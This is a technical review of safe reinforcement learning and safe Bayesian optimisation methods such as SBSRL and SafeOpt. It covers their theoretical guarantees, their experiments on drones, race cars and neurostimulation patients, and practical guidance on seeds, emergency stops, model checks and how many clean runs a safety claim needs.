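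Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples with GPs and 5 with neural networks. They describe the formula as a conservative worst-case bound and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. This is plausible because safety is ensured if at least one sampled model predicts a cost at least as high as the true cost for the chosen policy, even if no sampled model matches the true one. But the theorem does not cover so few samples.

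The experiments depart from the theory in other ways too. The main GP runs replaced the strict constraints with fixed penalties for exceeding them. They also drew a fresh random prediction at every time step instead of following one sampled function through the episode. In a separate comparison with 30 samples, this sampling shortcut and the sampling method from the proof gave similar rewards, and neither violated the constraints. A third method, which drew new functions after each episode, slightly violated them in one of the two tasks.

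### Results in simulation and on a race car

In the GP tests, SBSRL learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five random seeds for each. It met the cost limit in every episode. A version that applied the limit only to the GP's mean prediction exceeded the limit in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe, an earlier method that only explored for its first three or five episodes.

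The computing time for GPs grows with the cube of the number of readings, so Vignola and colleagues used five neural networks as the sampled models for larger problems. They tested this version on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres to reach a goal. The control system ran at 60 Hz, and the networks received 45 input values, including recent measurements to compensate for delays.

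The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact with the tyres. Before learning online, the car collected 25,000 transitions (about seven minutes of driving) with a safe but mediocre policy. Over the next 75 episodes, SBSRL improved on that policy's reward and kept the cost within the limit, while a version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. The experiment used three random seeds.

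In five simulated tasks, including control of a humanoid and a four-legged robot, the neural-network version stayed within the cost limit in every episode and achieved higher reward than SOOPER, a recent safe method. The theorems do not apply to this version. Training also began with data from a policy that may have been unsafe, so the safety result covers only the online phase.

### Random disturbances and resets

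Some systems, such as a robot in turbulent wind, follow a different path each time even with the same control. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) learn the probability distribution of the state at every moment, starting from at least one safe control. They replace returnability with a reset region, where the operator can bring the system back to its starting conditions. For a chemical reactor, this may be possible only before an irreversible reaction begins. A control qualifies if the system's estimated probability of ending in the reset region is high enough.

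The method runs each chosen control several times to estimate the distribution of states. It uses these estimates to predict the safety and reset probabilities of other controls, with confidence bounds. It then tries the most uncertain control that passes both the safety and reset tests.

The method keeps the probability of being safe above 1 − ε at each separate moment, which is a weaker requirement than keeping a whole run safe with that probability. With ε = 0.1, every run could spend a tenth of its time in the unsafe region, at different moments in different runs, and still meet the requirement. The distinction between risk per trial and risk per run therefore also applies within a single trajectory.

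The theorem guarantees safety and accurate predictions for the certified controls, but it doesn't guarantee how many controls the method will certify. Brogat-Motte and colleagues give an example with sufficiently smooth dynamics, where reaching accuracy η requires on the order of N = 1/η³ controls with N³ runs of each. Ignoring constants, η = 0.1 would require 1,000 controls and a billion runs of each.

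Their only experiment simulated a point moving in a plane. The search selected 1,000 controls and estimated safety probabilities from 200 simulated paths. With ε = 0.1, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70 over 1,000 controls. Always predicting 50% would give an error of at most 0.25. The model tends to predict a safety probability near zero where it has no data, so it probably underestimated safety, but it had learned little about most of the controls. Without safety limits, the error fell to 0.002.

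### Comparison with deep reinforcement learning

The methods with the strictest guarantees have been demonstrated on the smallest problems. "None" in the table means no proof covers the version researchers ran on large problems.

| Method | Main knowledge required | Proven promise during learning | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | Transitions, seed, norm bound | Every visited state is safe | Simulated maps of up to 150 × 150 squares |
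| SageDynX | Constraints, controllable safe set, norm and noise bounds | Every visited state is safe | Simulated drone with six state variables |
| SBSRL with GPs | Prior model, norm bound, initial safe policy | Expected cost within the limit in every episode | Simulated pendulum and cart |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues' method | Safe control with a reset, smoothness and norm bounds | A minimum probability of safety at each moment | Simulated point in a plane |
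| SBSRL with neural networks | Earlier data | None | Real race car, simulated humanoid |
| CPO and Lagrangian methods | A cost signal | None | Simulated robots with large neural-network policies |

Deep reinforcement learning under an average-cost limit needs no kernel, norm bound or certified safe set, but the agent typically exceeds the limit while it learns. These violations could destroy real equipment long before the policy became safe. They do no harm in a simulator, so an operator who has an accurate one loses little by training there.

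SBSRL with neural networks falls between the two groups. It learned on a real car from minutes of data, but its safety depended on a good initial dataset. An operator without a safe controller to collect that data needs to count the crashes during collection when comparing SBSRL with other methods.

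## Running the method on real equipment and judging the result

A safety guarantee holds only if the operator's choices satisfy its assumptions, and the operator makes most of those choices before the first trial. The steps below are in the order the operator would take them in a black-box search with a method such as SafeOpt. The example is again the drone near a wall, with a seed at gain 2.0 and a required clearance of 20 cm.

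### Choosing the parameters, the trial and the seed

The operator first decides which parameters to tune, over what range, and what happens in a trial. In an example from Stenger and colleagues, a cart balances a pole using a controller with four gains, of which they tune only one, between −10 and −2. Each trial lasts 30 seconds and includes three sudden changes in the cart's target position. They advise making the trial closely resemble the controller's real task. This also matters for safety, because a setting found to be safe has been shown to be safe only for the kind of trial that was run. A gain that is safe when a drone moves one metre might make it hit a wall when it moves three.

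The seed should be a setting that already works on this particular machine, and the operator should repeat it about ten times before the search to see how much margin it has and how noisy the measurements are. Ten repeats give only a rough estimate of the noise, though. If ten flights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the true value could be as high as 16 cm at 95% confidence, so 16 cm is the safer value to give the model.

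The machine can change during the search, which is often overlooked. As a battery drains or a bearing wears, the early readings no longer describe the machine's current behaviour. The operator can check for this by repeating the seed after every ten trials or so. If its readings drift downwards, the operator should pause the search and either fix the cause or discard the old readings.

### Measuring danger before damage occurs

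The safety quantity has to worsen gradually before anything breaks, and the threshold must leave room for an emergency stop. Suppose the drone approaches the wall at up to 1 m/s, and the stop takes 0.05 s to react and then slows the drone at 5 m/s². The drone travels 5 cm before braking and 10 cm while braking, so the stop must trigger at a clearance of 15 cm. If the search requires a clearance of 20 cm, there is a 5 cm margin between its limit and the point where the stop triggers.

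Whether 5 cm is enough depends on the source of the noise. If gusts make the real clearance vary with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a gain with an average clearance of 20 cm would trigger the stop in 31% of flights. To keep that share below 1%, the operator would have to raise the required average clearance to about 38 cm.

Another common error is to measure safety with a score averaged or summed over the whole trial, as the drone study by Berkenkamp and colleagues did. Such a score can hide a brief near-collision. The error shows up when a trial triggers an emergency stop despite scoring well above the safety threshold.

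Interrupted trials can also corrupt a score that adds up penalties. If an emergency stop ended one of the drone's 350-step trials after 100 steps, the total would include penalties from less than a third of the usual steps, and a dangerous controller could appear to be the best one yet. In the log, this error appears as unusually short trials with excellent scores. The operator should record interrupted trials as failures and keep their scores out of the model.

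### Fixing the model beforehand

Next, the operator sets the kernel, the length scale, the noise level and β, using simulations, data from similar machines or the repeated seed trials. For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a length scale of 0.05 for gains that could vary over a range of 0.7, because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 to affect performance greatly. If the operator is unsure, they suggest a short length scale and a high noise level and prior variance. These choices slow the search but make a violation less likely.

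The most dangerous error at this step is usually a length scale that is too long, which can be tempting because it may also make the search more efficient. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) tuned the tilt and beam width of simulated mobile-network antennas, then repeated the experiment with a length scale four times as long. The model fitted the smooth effect of tilt better, but they warn that the search also tried settings farther from known data, which increased the risk of unsafe choices. An operator who compared only the final performance might have preferred the longer length scale despite this risk.

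One possible remedy is to re-estimate the length scale during the run. In *Multidimensional Bayesian Estimation for Deep Brain Stimulation Using the SafeOpt Algorithm*, Cooper and Netoff (2022) simulated deep brain stimulation, a treatment that delivers electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain. They found that SafeOpt performed fairly well with wrong model settings and considerably better when it re-estimated them. However, SafeOpt's safety proof requires a kernel fixed in advance, so it does not cover re-estimation. The operator could compromise by accepting new values only when they shrink the safe set, but the proof does not cover this either.

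It is safer to do the estimation on different subjects. *SAFE-OPT* (2024) describes an algorithm of that name, separate from SafeOpt, for learning each patient's safety limits during brain stimulation. The researchers tested it on rats, using stimulation that could impair performance in a spatial memory task. They built a simulation from one group of rats and used it to choose the algorithm's configuration. They then ran the algorithm on new animals, so the test did not reuse the data used to configure it.

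### Setting an independent emergency stop

The emergency stop should work even if the model is completely wrong. It therefore needs its own sensor and rule, such as "cut the motors at 15 cm", and should not depend on the computer that runs the search. The operator should test it at the seed by triggering it.

A person can provide the independent check if there is time to review each setting. Yi, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Optimistic Safe Optimization with Projection to Distance-preserving, Quasi-physical Spaces*, tuned spinal stimulation for a patient who needed it to move their legs voluntarily. The patient's pain score served as the safety measurement, and clinicians could reject any recommended setting before applying it. They could recognise a dangerous setting even though there were too many possible electrode configurations, more than 10¹⁵, for them to search themselves.

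The common error here is to use the same sensor for the stop and the search. If that sensor overstates the clearance by 10 cm, the drone will be 5 cm from the wall when the stop acts at an apparent 15 cm. The stop's readings will match the search's, so the operator will see no warning in the log before the collision, except perhaps that the readings match too closely, down to the random noise. The operator should also log every stop and every rejected proposal, since a run with no recorded violations may have needed several interventions to stay safe.

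### Comparing predicted and measured margins

Before each trial, the log should record the setting, the predicted safety value μ(x), its standard deviation σ(x) and the lower bound. Afterwards, the operator adds the measured value y and calculates the standardised error

z = (y − μ(x))/√(σ²(x) + σₙ²),

where σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise. In the drone example, the model predicted a clearance of 51.6 cm at gain 2.46 with a standard deviation of 11.9 cm, and the noise adds 10 cm. The combined standard deviation is 15.5 cm, so a measured clearance of 20 cm would give z ≈ −2.

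If the model is right, the values of z behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, even though the algorithm uses earlier results to choose each trial. This gives two simple checks of the model.

- A value below −3 has about a 0.13% chance in any one trial and a 6.5% chance of appearing at all in 50 trials. The operator should stop and investigate.
- The average of z² should be close to 1. Over 30 trials, it exceeds 1.46 in only 5% of runs with a correct model. A higher average suggests that the length scale is too long or the assumed noise too low. An average below about 0.6 suggests that the model is too cautious.

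The average can mask errors at the edge of the safe set, where they matter most. Readings there may be repeatedly lower than predicted even if those near the seed match the predictions closely. The operator should therefore also check the trials with a large σ(x) separately. These checks can reveal a bad model before any trial is unsafe, whereas counting violations can reveal it only afterwards.

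The locations of the trials provide another clue. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, the drone search first tried gains close to the seed, then spread out coarsely to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated around the best gains. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* reports simulations in which standard Bayesian optimisation performed poorly when stimulation had only a small effect, because the model was too uncertain at the limits of the permitted parameter range and the algorithm ran too many trials there. SafeOpt often has good reason to try settings at the edge of its safe set, but trials that pile up at the limits of the permitted range while performance hardly changes suggest that noise is hiding the effect.

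### Stopping and confirming the result

Before the search starts, the operator should write down a stopping rule, such as a maximum width for the confidence bounds or a maximum number of trials. Otherwise the operator can easily stop just after a lucky reading. If ten settings are equally good and each gets one reading with a noise standard deviation of 10 points, the highest reading will average about 15 points above the true value. Choosing the setting with the highest lower bound reduces this bias but does not remove it.

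To avoid the problem, the operator finishes by alternating between the recommended setting and the seed, say ten times each, and uses only these new readings to measure the improvement. Alternating prevents wear or changing weather from favouring one setting. With the same noise, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, so an apparent improvement of 5 points could easily be luck. If the recommended setting does much worse in the new readings than it did during the search, the operator probably stopped on a lucky reading.

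### Results from machines, patients and simulations

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers or robots on real hardware. Most evidence specific to safe search comes from much smaller tests, and the studies define "unsafe" in different ways.

| Study | Test | Extent | Unsafe trials reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Two controller gains on a real drone | One run of 30 trials | None below the performance threshold |
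| Sui and colleagues | Spinal stimulation for hand grip | One patient, 564 trials over 10 weeks | None |
| Yi and colleagues | Spinal stimulation for leg movement | One patient | No count |
| *SAFE-OPT* | Brain stimulation in live rats | New animals after tuning on a first group | None above each animal's limit |
| Cooper and Netoff | Simulated deep brain stimulation | About 30 trials to converge with three parameters | Far fewer high-cost settings than ordinary Bayesian optimisation |
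| Castell Blasco and Bouton | Simulated antennas, one parameter at a time | 150 runs of 60 trials for each parameter | No count |

The drone study's comparison with ordinary Bayesian optimisation is based on one predicted first choice, which the experimenters did not report testing in flight. They also knew beforehand that some gains were stable and that others would make the drone crash, which an operator with an unfamiliar machine might not know.

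Sui and colleagues used StageOpt, which expands the safe set before it optimises, to help a patient with paralysed arms and legs grip objects. The algorithm used comparisons between stimuli to choose patterns for 32 electrodes. Separately, the experimenters tried every combination of stimulation frequency and strength within a narrow range. Keeping the range narrow was also a safety measure, so StageOpt was not the only reason there were no unsafe trials.

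The physicians were confident that the search had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations. After about 400, the fitted performance curve clearly exceeded the physicians' best choice. But the patient may also have improved over ten weeks of practice. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the patient's condition and response do not improve. Retesting the physicians' best pattern every week could have separated the patient's progress from the effect of better stimulation.

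Yi and colleagues deliberately accepted some unsafe trials. Their algorithm used an upper confidence bound to decide which settings were safe enough, whereas SafeOpt uses a lower one. In the clinic they set β to 1. If that value applied to the safety test, a setting could qualify with only a 16% chance of being safe under the model. They argue that violations are much rarer in practice because most settings are safe, and that the unsafe ones cause only short-term effects such as mild pain. The best configuration activated a hip muscle 10.5% more selectively than the human expert's choice, but clinical rules prevented a double-blind comparison. Without a count of painful trials, it is impossible to say how much less safe the faster search was for this patient.

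The rat study has the strongest design of the group because it separated tuning from testing and also ran ordinary Bayesian optimisation in new animals. The safe algorithm found suitable stimulation strengths in about as many trials as the ordinary one and never exceeded an animal's limit. The main parameter, stimulation strength, is fairly simple, so the result does not show how the method would handle many interacting electrodes.

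Cooper and Netoff tested a harder, three-parameter search, but only on an artificial cost function with noise based on experimental data. SafeOpt converged about as fast as ordinary Bayesian optimisation. It did worse when the stimulator could change its settings only in coarse steps, as one would expect if neighbouring settings are too far apart for a measurement at one to show that the next is safe. A real patient's response could change faster than the simulated function did.

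### Borrowing data from another machine

Measuring the effect of one new antenna setting in a live network can take a day, so an operator would like to use data from similar antennas. In the antenna study, Castell Blasco and Bouton's algorithm, CoSBO, first compares the antennas on a parameter that the operator has already explored, such as beam width. It then starts a SafeOpt search on the new parameter, such as tilt, using ten data points for that parameter from the most similar antenna. The model gives these points less weight than measurements from the antenna being tuned.

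The experimenters tested CoSBO on 15 simulated networks (five city maps with three levels of traffic), with ten starting points in each. With data from the most similar antenna, CoSBO found the best tilt about seven trials earlier than SafeOpt, which could save a week in a live network. The advantage was smaller for beam width. When the experimenters deliberately used data from the least similar antenna, CoSBO did about as well as SafeOpt.

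These results concern speed, not safety. In one example, the borrowed data created three separate safe regions at the start. This helps the search reach distant settings, but the method then treats settings that nobody has tried on this antenna as safe because of another antenna's measurements. Two antennas' coverage curves can be perfectly correlated even if one always serves 100 fewer users, so a high correlation does not show that both meet the same minimum coverage. Requiring a minimum correlation, as Castell Blasco and Bouton suggest for future work, would not fix this.

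The simulation avoided part of the problem because the experimenters knew the lowest and highest values of every function and used them to rescale each one to run from 0 to 1. They set the safety threshold at 0.4 on this scale. If coverage ranges from 200 to 1,000 users, 0.4 means 520 users. An operator who wrongly believed that the lowest value was 100 would set the threshold at 460. Measuring the true minimum on a live network would require trying the worst setting, which a safe search should prevent.

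The confidence level was also fairly low. The value of β gives a band of about 1.4 standard deviations by the paper's formula, so a setting at the edge of the safe set has about an 8% chance of being unsafe under the model. With 150 runs for each parameter, a count of violations would have been informative.

### How many clean runs a safety claim needs

Suppose a method has an unknown probability p of including at least one unsafe trial in a run. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no run is unsafe, we can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, every failure rate above

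p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 20 runs, this is close to 3/n.

| Clean independent runs | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% |
| 3 | Above 63% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 50 | Above 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

The single drone run therefore rules out almost no failure rates per run, and the three clean runs of GoSafeOpt on a robot arm rule out only rates above 63%. If one run is unsafe, the operator needs 473 runs in total, instead of 299, to rule out a rate of 1% or more.

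The 564 trials in the spinal-stimulation study all came from one patient and one model, so they were not independent. If they had been, the absence of violations would rule out rates above 0.53% per trial. As evidence about the next patient, the study provides only one independent observation. Similarly, repeated runs on one machine show how the method works on that machine, but not on others of the same type.

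Few laboratories can carry out 299 runs. With 30 trials per run and five minutes per trial, they would take 31 days of continuous operation. Simulations can provide thousands of runs, as they did in the tests of SafeOpt's heuristic bounds, but the resulting failure rate applies only to machines that behave like the simulated ones. Any claim that failures are rare on real equipment therefore depends partly on assumptions, and the log of predicted and measured margins is the best evidence for or against them.

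Counting only selected runs can make a poor method look safe. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Five runs will all be safe 33% of the time. If researchers try three configurations with five runs each, there is a 70% chance that at least one configuration will have no unsafe runs. They would need new runs of the chosen configuration for a fair estimate.

Small comparisons between methods can mislead in the same way. Suppose that ordinary Bayesian optimisation has three unsafe runs out of ten and the safe method has none out of ten. If the two methods were equally safe and three of the 20 runs were unsafe, all three would come from the ordinary method about 11% of the time. A comparison is also uninformative if the ordinary method has no violations either, because the task may not contain enough dangerous settings to test either method's safety.

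### What a report should include

A reader can judge a claim of safe optimisation only if the report includes the following.

- The seed settings, their measured margin, and how the researchers knew they were safe. If an earlier search found the seed, the report should include that search's failures.
- The value and source of every bound, including β, the length scale, the noise level and any slope limit or norm bound. "Estimated from the true function" and "estimated from ten seed trials" support very different claims.
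- All tuning done beforehand, whether in a simulator or on the machine, and the number of configurations that the researchers rejected.
- The number of runs and trials, and the number of runs with at least one violation.
- The size of each violation, since a count treats a near miss and a crash alike.
- Every emergency stop, human veto and interrupted trial.
- The result of staying at the seed for the same number of trials.

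The last item shows what the search gained in return for its risk. Staying at the seed involves almost no new danger, so a safe method that barely improves on it has little value, even if it never violates a constraint. The same baseline reveals drift. If performance at the seed rises by 10% over ten weeks, a 12% improvement from the search is much less impressive.

The report should also state whether it counts true or measured violations. With a sensor error of 10 cm, a flight with a true clearance of 25 cm gives a reading below the 20 cm limit 31% of the time, and one with a true clearance of 15 cm appears safe just as often. Simulations can count true violations. On hardware, researchers usually have only the readings, so they should report the noise level with the count.

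Publishing the code and the raw log lets others find errors in the description. The drone paper, for instance, gives a formula that places the starting controller slightly below the safety threshold, probably because of a sign error. It also gives a prior standard deviation of 5% of the starting performance and a noise standard deviation of 10%. Even if the starting controller were 5% above the threshold, the model would need about 20 readings there to certify it as safe by its lower confidence bound. In the experiment, the search spread out after its first three trials, so the printed values cannot fully describe what the drone did. Berkenkamp and colleagues published an implementation of the algorithm, which others can use as a starting point for resolving the discrepancy.

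Even complete reports are hard to compare when each group uses its own machine and definition of failure. Stenger and colleagues found no standard benchmark problems for controller tuning and started a small open collection called TuneControl. For safe methods, such a collection would need tasks with known unsafe regions, fixed seeds and realistic noise. It should also withhold the true slopes and length scales from the algorithms, since an operator would not have them.
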